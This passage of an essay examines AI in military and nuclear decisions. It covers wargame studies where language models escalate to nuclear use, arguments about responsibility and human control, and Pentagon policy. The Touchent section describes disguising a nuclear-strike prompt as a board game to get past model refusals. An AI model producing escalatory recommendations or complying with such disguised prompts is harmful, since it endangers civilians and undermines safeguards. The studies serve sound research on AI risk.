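The last column shows how much the result depends on the sensor. An officer rarely knows the true rate of false alarms, particularly for a new system, so she has to allow for it being higher than the rate in the manual. Suppose the prior is one in a thousand and she thinks there is one chance in ten that the system gives a false alarm every 100 hours. Her average estimate of the false-alarm rate then rises about elevenfold, and the chance that the alarm is real drops from 91% to 48%.

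Petrov's point about the five missiles works the same way. If only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few, but half of all false alarms would show so few, then seeing five missiles makes an attack 50 times less likely relative to a false alarm. That alone would lower the probability of an attack from 91% to about 17%. These figures are invented, and an officer in Petrov's position has to judge the right ones.

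Even a 91% chance that an attack is real would not be enough to decide whether to retaliate, since about one such alarm in eleven would be false. The decision also depends on what a country would lose by waiting. A country with missile submarines that would survive a first strike loses much less than one that could lose its whole arsenal.

### Whether software could supply the prior and the doubt

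Software can do this arithmetic instantly and avoid the mistake, which a frightened officer might make, of treating a 99% detection rate as 99% certainty. It still needs a prior and an estimate of the sensor's reliability.

AI forecasters now roughly match strong human ones on events a few months away, but this doesn't show that they could supply the prior too, because those forecasts can be scored against what happened. A week without an attack is very likely if the prior is one in a million per hour and still fairly likely if it is one in a thousand, and no number of quiet weeks shows what the right figure is on the worst day of a crisis. Nobody can therefore check whether a machine's prior, or a general's, is any good. More information would not necessarily have helped in 1983 either. A program that read the news that September could well have raised its prior because of the airliner,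 which would have made a false alarm seem more credible.

It is easier to see how engineers could build doubt about the sensor into the software. They could make it wait for confirmation from a second sensor that works on a different principle, such as ground radar. They could also reserve some probability for faults nobody has thought of. Requiring confirmation would probably have stopped the 1983 alarm, since none came, and the rule would have worked the same way whoever was on shift.

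But Oko already had a program for filtering out reflections, and that program failed. Engineers can list only the faults they know about, so somebody has to judge how much to allow for the rest. Petrov could do so because he knew how hastily others had built the system. An officer trained only to read the screen would have had less information for that judgement, as would a program given only the manufacturer's error rate.

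### The first wargames with language models

The United States and China have both said that people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but language models may still write the assessments those people read. Researchers have put language models in wargames, which are simulated conflicts with set rules, to find out what the models tend to recommend. Two studies from 2024 established this approach.

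Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight countries interacting over 14 turns, with each turn representing a day. One language model controlled all eight countries in each game. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human preferences to make it less harmful. On each turn the model chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. Games began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack.

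All five models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes in summarizing the results. No people played the game, so the study can't show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been.

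*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions of national security experts and language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The 214 experts played in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same scenario separately, in 80 simulated games for each configuration. Players chose among 21 actions over two moves, the second of which came after an AI-enabled American weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

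The study's results are more mixed than Payne's summary, which says the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired on first. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to use the AI weapon for automated targeting, which could escalate the crisis in another way.

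The models also role-played poorly. When Lamparth and colleagues had each model simulate a discussion among team members, the members agreed far too readily. Describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the team chose. GPT-3.5 chose to fire on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of these was to avoid escalating the crisis.

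### Nuclear crises in the 2026 studies

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each action had a hidden score, such as 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones meant for the battlefield) and 1,000 for all-out war.

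At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. In games without one, its highest action had a median score of 175, well below nuclear use, and it lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, the median was 900, and it won 75% of them. All-out war occurred three times, all in games with deadlines. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose lesser nuclear options, but a random accident built into the simulation raised its action to the maximum.

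The game's rules matter for interpreting these figures. The side that takes the more escalatory action on a turn gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gains enough territory wins outright. Both sides lose forces in the fighting, but civilian deaths do not affect who wins. A player that wants to win therefore has a strong incentive to escalate one step further than its opponent. No human group played, so nobody knows how often people would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules.

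A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It tested eight models from American and Chinese developers on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. It collected about 380,000 answers by varying the country and the wording and repeating every question five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use either conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats made up 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

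Part of the gap between 2% and 95% comes from how nuclear use was counted. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices, and a game counted if either side used a nuclear weapon even once. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the rules, the deadlines and the way one side's escalation provokes the other's. Single questions leave out those dynamics, which are present in real crises.

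The models also often changed their answers when the benchmark repeated a prompt. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model picked a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree with each other just as often. When North Korea was the country seeking advice, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time, compared with about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias because it may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine.

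*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with student groups in crises without nuclear options. The models received the briefings and choices that the students had received in four training exercises, on subjects such as Taiwan and Greenland. They picked the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. With three to six options per choice, the second-round figures are roughly what random picks would produce. The students may be a weak standard, though, because there seems to have been only one group per role, and a second group might have chosen differently. Both students and models chose more severe actions in the second round, and the models mostly justified theirs in terms of cooperation and stability.

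### From simulated escalation to real advice

GPT-5.2 appears in several of these studies, and its rate of nuclear use depends so much on the set-up that a single figure would be meaningless. In the benchmark, it chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. In Payne's simulation, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. In a game from Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), it launched a nuclear attack in 93% to 100% of runs.

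Touchent designed his game to make launching attractive. The model advises a country with nuclear weapons against one that has none. A launch always wins, and no retaliation is possible. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics. He presented the scenario as a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about nuclear use. The high launch rates come from wording he chose partly to get around those refusals. An official who asked the same model directly might get no recommendation.

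The language of the prompt can affect whether a model launches. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs but 17% of Japanese runs. Touchent also tested the model when its side was already winning, keeping the prompt in English and telling the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition whatever the language, so using Japanese is not a general safeguard.

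Prompts can also reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with one small model, Mistral-7B. Instructing the model to write down some thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57%. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, cut the score by up to 48%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

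That conclusion seems premature. If fewer than 50 words can more than halve a model's escalation score, another 50 might well raise it, perhaps if they came from a staff officer who wants "decisive options". Elbaum and Panter also acknowledge that they did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their other aims. A model that gave in to every demand would have done very well on their test but would be a poor adviser in a real crisis.

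The effect of having no real stakes is harder to assess. Nobody dies in a simulation, and a model may treat it as a game because its training text contains many games. Rivera and colleagues tried to limit this by telling the models that their actions had real consequences and not mentioning a simulation. Human players have the same problem, since they know that the strikes they order will not happen. Comparing models with human players is therefore fair in this respect, but neither group's choices show what it would do in a real crisis.

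In a real headquarters, a model would also advise rather than decide, and none of these studies measured what leaders do with its advice. A model that suggests a nuclear threat in one answer out of five might make such threats seem more normal, as Jensen and colleagues fear, or its users might learn to ignore it. Inconsistent advice is a more immediate problem, because a staff that asks only once will not know that a second run would have given a different answer. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found similar inconsistency in five older models that wrote their recommendations freely instead of choosing from a list.

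Results also go out of date when developers replace a model, and the replacement isn't reliably closer to human judgement. In the Taiwan game, GPT-3.5 matched the experts on more actions than either of its successors did. Developers have since released stronger models than Payne's three. An armed force would have to test each version with its own prompts, databases and deadlines. Even that would give limited assurance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

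The games also test a different task from the one Petrov faced. Rivera, Lamparth and Payne all told their players accurately what the other side had done and had them choose a response, whereas Petrov had to work out whether anything had happened at all. A model that is restrained in a wargame could still accept a false alarm as fact.

### Fear, fatigue and refusal

The case for relying less on people starts with the stress of a crisis, which can lead them to misread what is happening. Petrov was on a 12-hour shift when the siren sounded after midnight. He compared it to sitting on a hot frying pan, and another officer had to shout at him to stay calm and do his job. The crew of the *Vincennes* misread their own ship's data and shot down an airliner. Payne draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who described how leaders misread each other's intentions and mistake defensive preparations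 for preparations to attack.

Software doesn't get tired, but it can misjudge an opponent. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 systematically underestimated how aggressive its opponents would be. In two games, Gemini's output cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 launched a devastating nuclear attack. Language models are trained on human writing, so they have probably picked up some of the human errors in it.

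People who want to keep humans in these decisions reply that hesitation and refusal have prevented launches. Petrov is the usual example. Another is from the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, when American ships dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. By some accounts, its exhausted captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, until Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, talked him out of it. If those accounts are right, the episode supports both sides, because fatigue and misperception nearly caused a launch and a second person stopped it.

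Fear may restrain leaders in a nuclear crisis. Payne suggests that the taboo against using nuclear weapons rests partly on horror at their effects, a feeling that a model can describe but presumably does not have. Payne also suggests that intense fear shaped how Kennedy and Khrushchev responded in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Lamparth and colleagues cite research on earlier American wargames in which play became more "rational", and nuclear use increased, when computer models replaced human players. But fear can also push a leader towards launching, if she thinks an enemy strike will destroy her missiles before she can use them.

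The historical record can't show how reliable human restraint is. Payne raises the possibility of survivorship bias, since the only crises available to study ended without nuclear use, and the taboo might break under pressure nobody has yet experienced. The small sample makes this worse. Suppose there have been ten occasions on which one person's mistake could have led to a launch. If people fail on 10% of such occasions, there is still about a 35% chance that all ten end safely. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* recounts that General George Butler, who took over the US Strategic Air Command in 1991, credited the peaceful end of the Cold War to "some combination of skill, luck and divine intervention" and suspected that the last had contributed most.

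Refusal can also do harm, because an officer who might block a mistaken launch might also block a warning of a real attack. Suppose a warning has to pass through three officers, who each pass on half of false alarms and 95% of real warnings. If they judge independently, they block 87.5% of false alarms but also 14% of real warnings. Whether that is worthwhile again depends on the prior probability of an attack. When attacks are extremely unlikely, nearly every alarm is false, and the officers do far more good than harm.

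Three officers who look at the same screen are also unlikely to be fully independent, and will tend to make the same mistake. It would help more if one of them had the radar data, or knew as much about the satellites as Petrov did.

Incentives also affect officers' decisions. RFE/RL reports that Petrov's superiors first praised him and, he said, promised him a reward, but later reprimanded him over his paperwork and reassigned him. He believed the false alarm had embarrassed senior officers and scientists. If officers expect trouble for dismissing an alarm and none for passing it on, most will probably pass it on.

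## Moral and legal reasons for a human decision

If AI came to identify targets and predict civilian casualties with fewer errors than any officer, a person who checked its decisions would usually make them less accurate. There would have to be some other reason to keep her. One possible reason is that somebody must be accountable for a killing. Others are the dignity of the person killed, the kind of judgement the law demands, and a soldier's power to refuse.

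### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a situation in which a machine causes a wrong and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an uncrewed aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It makes no mistake about who they are. It has calculated, perhaps, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow looks for someone to charge instead. His argument runs roughly as follows:

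1. An army fights justly only if somebody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers of an autonomous weapon cannot answer for choices they could neither predict nor control, unless they were negligent.
3. The commander who sent it cannot answer for them either, because the weapon chose its own target.
4. The weapon cannot answer for them, because nobody can punish it.
5. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons.

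Sparrow defends the first premise as the least an army owes its enemies. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, he says, they die like vermin, and their families never learn who decided and why. He also considers whether the weapon itself could be punished, by docking a robot's wages, locking it up or destroying it. He argues that none of these would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that moved people as human suffering does. But a robot that could suffer like that would be a moral person, so sending it to die would be no better than sending a human soldier.

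Sparrow's argument covers less than its title suggests. He accepts that the weapons of 2007 were like long-range artillery, whose users are responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. He also accepts that requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, though he expects competition between armies to end that practice. His argument is more troubling for decision-support software, because he doubts whether a pilot can be responsible for a strike if an AI gave him wrong information about which aircraft were hostile.

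Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the premise about commanders using Sparrow's own comparison of autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices but cannot bear full responsibility for them. They reply that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, is clearly responsible for killings by the children it abducted in and around Uganda, along with the adults who helped him arm them. Similarly, someone who lets a learner driver take a car out alone can't excuse himself by saying that she made her own decisions, because letting her drive alone was negligent precisely because of her limited competence.

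For less independent machines, Simpson and Müller compare blame for civilian deaths to blame for a collapsed bridge. If the bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. If it collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it when it was marked for five, the driver is to blame. If it met a sensible standard and fell in the kind of flood that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is. With weapons, governments would have to set a standard for how reliably the weapon spares civilians, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to stay within the conditions it covers. Some civilians might still die without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this if the weapon exposes civilians to less risk than an all-human army would and the risk is as low as the technology allows.

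Their reply works well against Sparrow's own case. A commander who releases a weapon that might kill prisoners because holding them is too great a burden is reckless, whether or not he foresaw this particular bombing. Porter makes a related argument in a doctoral thesis, tracing responsibility to the people who chose to delegate, even if they later had no control over what the system did.

Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". Her consent makes it less unfair to punish her. But it gives her no influence over the weapon, so a government could hire someone just to resign when things go wrong. The arrangement makes sense only if she can also prevent the weapon from being used.

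Criminal law leaves a larger gap in responsibility than moral argument does. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime. It also holds commanders responsible for crimes by their forces that they should have known about and failed to prevent, but this doesn't cover a weapon's actions, because a weapon cannot commit a crime. A commander who carelessly trusted a bad system might therefore have done something terrible without being guilty of a war crime. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses the legal scholar Neha Jain's work on existing doctrines that might cover such cases. States are easier to hold to account in one respect, because Additional Protocol I makes a state that breaks its rules liable for compensation even if no individual has been convicted.

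The part of Sparrow's argument that survives gives a reason for people to make, and take responsibility for, the decision to use a weapon in a given place and for a given purpose, but it doesn't show that a person must approve every shot. It also gives commanders a reason to care about predictability as well as accuracy. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US defence studies centre in Hawaii, argues that the law requires commanders to reasonably foresee the effects of using weapons, but does not require the weapons to have intentions. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus likewise concludes that unpredictability is currently the main problem with autonomous weapons.

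A lower error rate doesn't necessarily solve that problem. Suppose one system is wrong 2% of the time, but only in snow, while another is wrong 0.5% of the time with no pattern anyone can find. A commander can avoid using the less accurate system in winter, and she is clearly at fault if she doesn't. With the other system, she can only accept the errors or stop using it altogether.

### Dignity, and the missile that understands nothing

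Many people feel that it is worse to die by a machine's choice than by a person's, even if the death is equally lawful. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, tries to explain why, starting from an essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Nagel held that even in war, whatever one person does to another must be directed at him as a person, and not merely at the situation he is part of. Applied to autonomous weapons, the reasoning is:

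1. An attacker must treat the people he kills as persons.
2. To do that, he must decide to kill them because of something about them, such as their being combatants.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, nobody makes that decision about the person it kills.
4. Therefore the killing wrongs him, even if he was a lawful target.

Sparrow himself raises the obvious objection that a missile doesn't understand the value of a life either. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away probably has no idea who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If the officer can still respect the people his missile kills, it is hard to see why a commander who launches an autonomous weapon can't. On this view, the weapon is a tool, and the person who uses it does the killing.

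Sparrow concedes that his argument works in its strong form only if the robot itself does the killing, and that many weapons now in development will probably have no agency at all. He therefore appeals to convention. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no pain, yet armies treat it as a crime because it expresses contempt, and what counts as contempt depends partly on what people think. Surveys find strong public hostility to robots that kill, so Sparrow argues that using them expresses contempt too. He admits that this is a much weaker basis than critics of the weapons would like, but thinks it is enough to justify a ban.

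Sparrow's argument makes the wrong of using autonomous weapons depend on public opinion, which could change if people got used to them. A reply to Sparrow, also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), denies any real moral difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones. It adds that if an army could permissibly send soldiers, sending machines that would kill fewer civilians is compatible with respect.

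The dignity argument is hard to defend if machines make fewer errors. Requiring a human decision would mainly protect the dignity of enemy combatants, who may lawfully be killed anyway, while the extra errors of a human force would harm civilians. Few civilians would accept a higher risk of death so that a human would make the decision to kill enemy soldiers.

Some killings that a person approves are also wrong under the dignity argument. The Israeli officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets could hardly have considered each one as a person in that time. Anyone who takes dignity seriously should therefore ask for much more than a human in the loop.

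### Whether proportionality needs a human mind

People often cite the rule of proportionality as the point at which the law itself requires a human:

1. An attacker must judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive.
2. That judgement means weighing values in particular circumstances, which is more than calculation.
3. Machines cannot weigh values in this way.
4. Therefore a person must make the judgement.

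The third premise, about machines, may not stay true. Sparrow says the judgement depends on how much the attack would achieve, what other means could achieve it, whether the chance will come again, and which weapons are at hand. In 2016 he found it hard to imagine a computer handling all this without human-level general intelligence. Language models can now discuss every item on his list, and Claude reportedly drafts legal justifications for strikes in Maven. A model could write a fluent justification without judging soundly, but researchers could test for this by giving models and military lawyers the same hypothetical attacks.

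*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* disputes a related argument by the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, that machines can't do moral reasoning because nobody can reduce it to rules. The argument counts against Arkin's proposed "ethical governor", a component that would hold a weapon to programmed rules. It is weaker against language models, which learn from examples without anyone writing down the rules.

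Sparrow has another argument against leaving only the difficult cases to people. If a machine can't make ethical judgements reliably, he says, it can't reliably identify the cases where its judgement is doubtful. This seems too strong. A junior doctor may know that a case needs a surgeon without knowing how to operate, and a weapon could refer to a person every attack that might kill even one civilian. The harder problem is that the weapon wouldn't refer an attack if it wrongly predicted that no civilians would be killed.

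The second premise would hold however good the machines became. Suppose that destroying a bridge would delay an enemy brigade by a day and probably kill five civilians. One careful officer approves the attack and another refuses, though they agree on every fact. There is no established correct answer to judge them against, so "fewer errors" has no clear meaning here. Software trained on past decisions would reproduce whatever balance the earlier officers struck, and whoever chose those decisions for training would in effect have set the value of a civilian's life. People who give the calculation to a machine still make that choice, but earlier and perhaps without noticing.

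Additional Protocol I also places legal duties on the people who plan or decide upon an attack. In the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected from the attack. States could change the law, but for now a commander who follows an accurate machine must still be able to explain why she judged the attack proportionate.

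In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, published in April 2026 after Anthropic refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons, Rosa Villar argues that approval often falls short of this. A civilian who joins the fighting loses his protection only while he takes part, so whether an attack on him is lawful depends on what he is doing at the time. According to Villar, targeting software turns scattered data into a finished target profile, and the officer who approves it never sees the circumstances she is supposed to judge. Villar does not object to software that only presents the information and leaves the person to draw the conclusion. Her criticism applies to a screen that shows only a name and a score, but it would apply less if the officer could open the images and messages behind the profile and had time to examine them.

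### Mercy and refusal

Other arguments worry about a machine that makes the wrong choice. The argument from refusal worries about one that does exactly what its owner wants:

1. A ruler who orders an atrocity needs many people to carry it out.
2. Some of them may refuse, stall or tell others, and the ruler knows this.
3. Weapons that obey whoever controls them do none of these things.
4. Therefore replacing soldiers with such weapons removes a limit on what a ruler can do.

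Since the Nuremberg trials, obeying a superior has been no general defence to a war crime, so soldiers must refuse orders that are plainly unlawful. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, went further during the My Lai massacre in March 1968. He landed between US soldiers and Vietnamese villagers and had his crew cover him while he got some of the villagers out. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other officers led the troops in.

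Xu's case shows how weak the limit can be, and most soldiers at My Lai did not resist. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, cites a 2006 survey of troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office, in which 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. Still, a ruler may hesitate if he can't tell which units will obey.

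Better accuracy doesn't weaken this argument, because it also makes a weapon more effective at carrying out unlawful orders. But a single human in the loop offers little protection against such orders. Suppose each person asked to take part in a massacre has a 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others. If the plan needs one officer's approval, it has a 90% chance of going ahead. If it needs 20 people, there is only a 12% chance that none of them refuses, and among 2,000 people a ruler should expect about 200 refusals. A targeting cell that shrinks from 2,000 people to 20 loses much of this protection, even if people still approve every strike.

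Engineers could build refusal into software, and some language models already decline to answer direct questions about nuclear use. But whoever controls the model can retrain it or replace it with one that complies, and change every copy at once. A ruler who wants obedient soldiers has to persuade or frighten them one unit at a time. A ruler with an army of machines would still need people to fuel, load and repair them, and some of those people could still refuse.

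Mercy is different, because it concerns people whom soldiers may lawfully kill. George Orwell wrote that, while fighting in Spain, he did not shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. The law would have allowed him to shoot, and a weapon with perfect aim and perfect legal judgement would have done so unless somebody had programmed it to spare men in that position.

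Arkin cites studies suggesting that reluctance to kill was once common. In one from the Second World War, only 15% of the American soldiers interviewed had fired at enemy positions, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since questioned how the study arrived at that figure, and soldiers may hold their fire out of fear as well as pity, so it is hard to say how many lives mercy saves. Mercy is also uneven, since a soldier may spare a man who reminds him of his brother and shoot one who doesn't.

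The laws of war forbid attacking anyone who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Sparrow considers recognising such people one of the hardest tasks for a machine, even in open country or at sea, because an unconscious soldier may look much like one lying in ambush.

### Arkin's case for machines that obey the law better

Arkin believes that the way soldiers behave is the best argument for replacing some of them. Put as premises, his case is:

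1. Soldiers often break the law of war, partly because of fear, anger and stress.
2. Engineers can build machines that have no such emotions and no need to protect themselves.
3. Such machines could therefore obey the law better and kill fewer civilians.
4. If they can, armies may have a duty to use them.

Arkin's evidence for the first premise comes mostly from the Surgeon General's survey. About 10% of the troops reported mistreating civilians, by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment. The answers are self-reported, and many describe attitudes rather than conduct, but soldiers have little reason to exaggerate their own abuses. In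 a later article, Arkin writes that expecting widespread compliance from people at the pace of modern combat is "unreasonable and perhaps unattainable".

At a checkpoint, a frightened soldier may fire at a car that fails to slow down, because by the time he is sure about the driver it may be too late. A robot can wait because it doesn't need to protect itself, and the worst outcome is that it is destroyed. Arkin also expects machines to have better sensors, to combine information faster and to avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new facts to what they already believe. He thinks this contributed to the *Vincennes* shootdown.

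Much of Arkin's argument supports using robots, but not making them autonomous. A person who operates the checkpoint robot from a safe building has no need to shoot early either, as long as the radio link works. Fear and anger also do little to explain errors made in an office. The analysts who left a school in Minab on a target list were not under fire, and a machine using the same outdated record would have had no basis for removing the school. The argument is strongest for close combat, where it is also hardest for machines to identify civilians. Arkin lists this among the unsolved problems and says it is too early to know whether his project will succeed.

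In IEEE Spectrum, Arkin writes that if robots can exceed human performance in obeying the law, "there may even exist a moral imperative" to use them. Existing law also supports this view, since it requires attackers to take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons. A commander with a proven autonomous weapon would need a good reason to choose a less discriminating weapon. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) concludes more modestly that states should keep developing such weapons and not ban them yet.

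Sparrow objects that doing better than soldiers is the wrong standard. An officer who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't defend himself by pointing out that others kill three. This objection holds for the officer, who could have done better, but it is less persuasive against a government choosing between two forces that will both make mistakes, because the civilians who would have died under the worse choice have a claim too.

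Simpson and Müller reach a conclusion close to Arkin's without simply counting deaths. In their example, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another nearly eliminates the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million, leaving 11. The second policy is still objectionable, because it makes some people less safe for the benefit of others. A weapon could have the same fault if it killed fewer civilians overall but more police officers, or more members of a minority whose phone records resemble those of militants. In their view, the weapon must reduce the risk for the civilians exposed to it, not just the total.

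The duty Arkin proposes also depends on how armies would use the weapons. If a machine halves civilian deaths per strike but commanders order three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half. Sparrow adds that governments may go to war more readily when none of their own soldiers will die.

One item on Arkin's list, that machines could watch the soldiers they work with and report violations, does not require autonomy. An army could go further and let software block a strike that a person has ordered, while still requiring a person to order it. This would add a check that is unaffected by anger, and soldiers could still refuse to strike.

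### Keeping a person to take the blame

An institution that must show somebody is responsible may be tempted to keep a person in place mainly for that purpose. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame for a failure she had little control over, even if nobody planned it. This protects the reputation of the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

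During the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, so operators had to infer it from a tank, which misled them. Managers had also tolerated a recurring fault in the pipes for weeks.

When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, reports again concentrated on the crew. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had handed control to the pilots, and one of them had raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The nose rose so far that the computer treated the readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had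 begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. The software failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that the safety driver was probably at fault, not Uber. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

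She had apparently been looking down shortly before the crash, so she was not blameless. Elish's point is about how much of the blame operators should bear. Because operators often do make mistakes, it is easy to end an investigation once one is found. Operators are not always blamed, though. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, investigators traced the fault to its software. The public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, and by then months of inquiry had already implicated the manufacturer.

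A military reviewer who approves hundreds of targets a day signs off on every strike, but people not named on the form took the decisions that made an error likely. To blame her fairly, investigators would have to show that she had the authority to refuse, enough time to examine the target, and information that could have revealed the mistake. Her authority to refuse is only nominal if refusing a target means a bad performance report.

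The same conditions apply to everyone else involved, but for different decisions:

| Person | What he or she can fairly answer for | What that requires |
|---|---|---|
| Minister or senior official | Approving the system and the rate of error it may have | Honest test results; power to reject the system |
| Engineer | Known defects and conditions nobody tested | Reports of failures in the field; power to delay release |
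| Commander | Where to use the system, and how many targets each reviewer gets | Knowledge of its limits; power to slow the pace |
| Approving officer | Accepting a target that a reasonable check would have stopped | The evidence behind the recommendation; time; freedom to refuse |

Records make it possible to apply these tests. DKI APCSS argues that software can make responsibility clearer because it can log what information people considered and which options they rejected, whereas human decisions under stress have always been hard to reconstruct. The log has to cover the commander's choices as well as the reviewer's clicks. Otherwise it will only add detail about the reviewer, who is in the "crumple zone" and may be blamed for failures they had little control over.

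Responsibility for Minab depends on what each person knew and had the authority to do. An officer who approved the school as a target from a database entry that looked current had the authority to refuse but no information that would have led her to. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders went ahead despite warnings about old records, when they had both a reason to wait and the authority to do so. They would then bear much more responsibility than the officer, even if someone else gave the final approval.

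## What governments and companies require of human control

An officer who approves a strike can fairly be held responsible for it only if she could see the evidence, had time to examine it and was free to refuse. Governments could write those conditions into rules, but their rules so far mostly require that a person be able to use judgement, and leave commanders to decide how much.

### Directive 3000.09

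The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and updated it in 2023. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". (A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.)

The directive's requirement for human judgement does not mean that a person must approve every strike. A commander can exercise her judgement by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon that then picks its own targets. The requirement also concerns the weapon's design, so a weapon whose screen displays all the evidence could meet it even if the officer has four seconds to look. The directive separately requires people who use such weapons to take appropriate care and obey the law of war, but it sets no minimum time and doesn't list what they must see.

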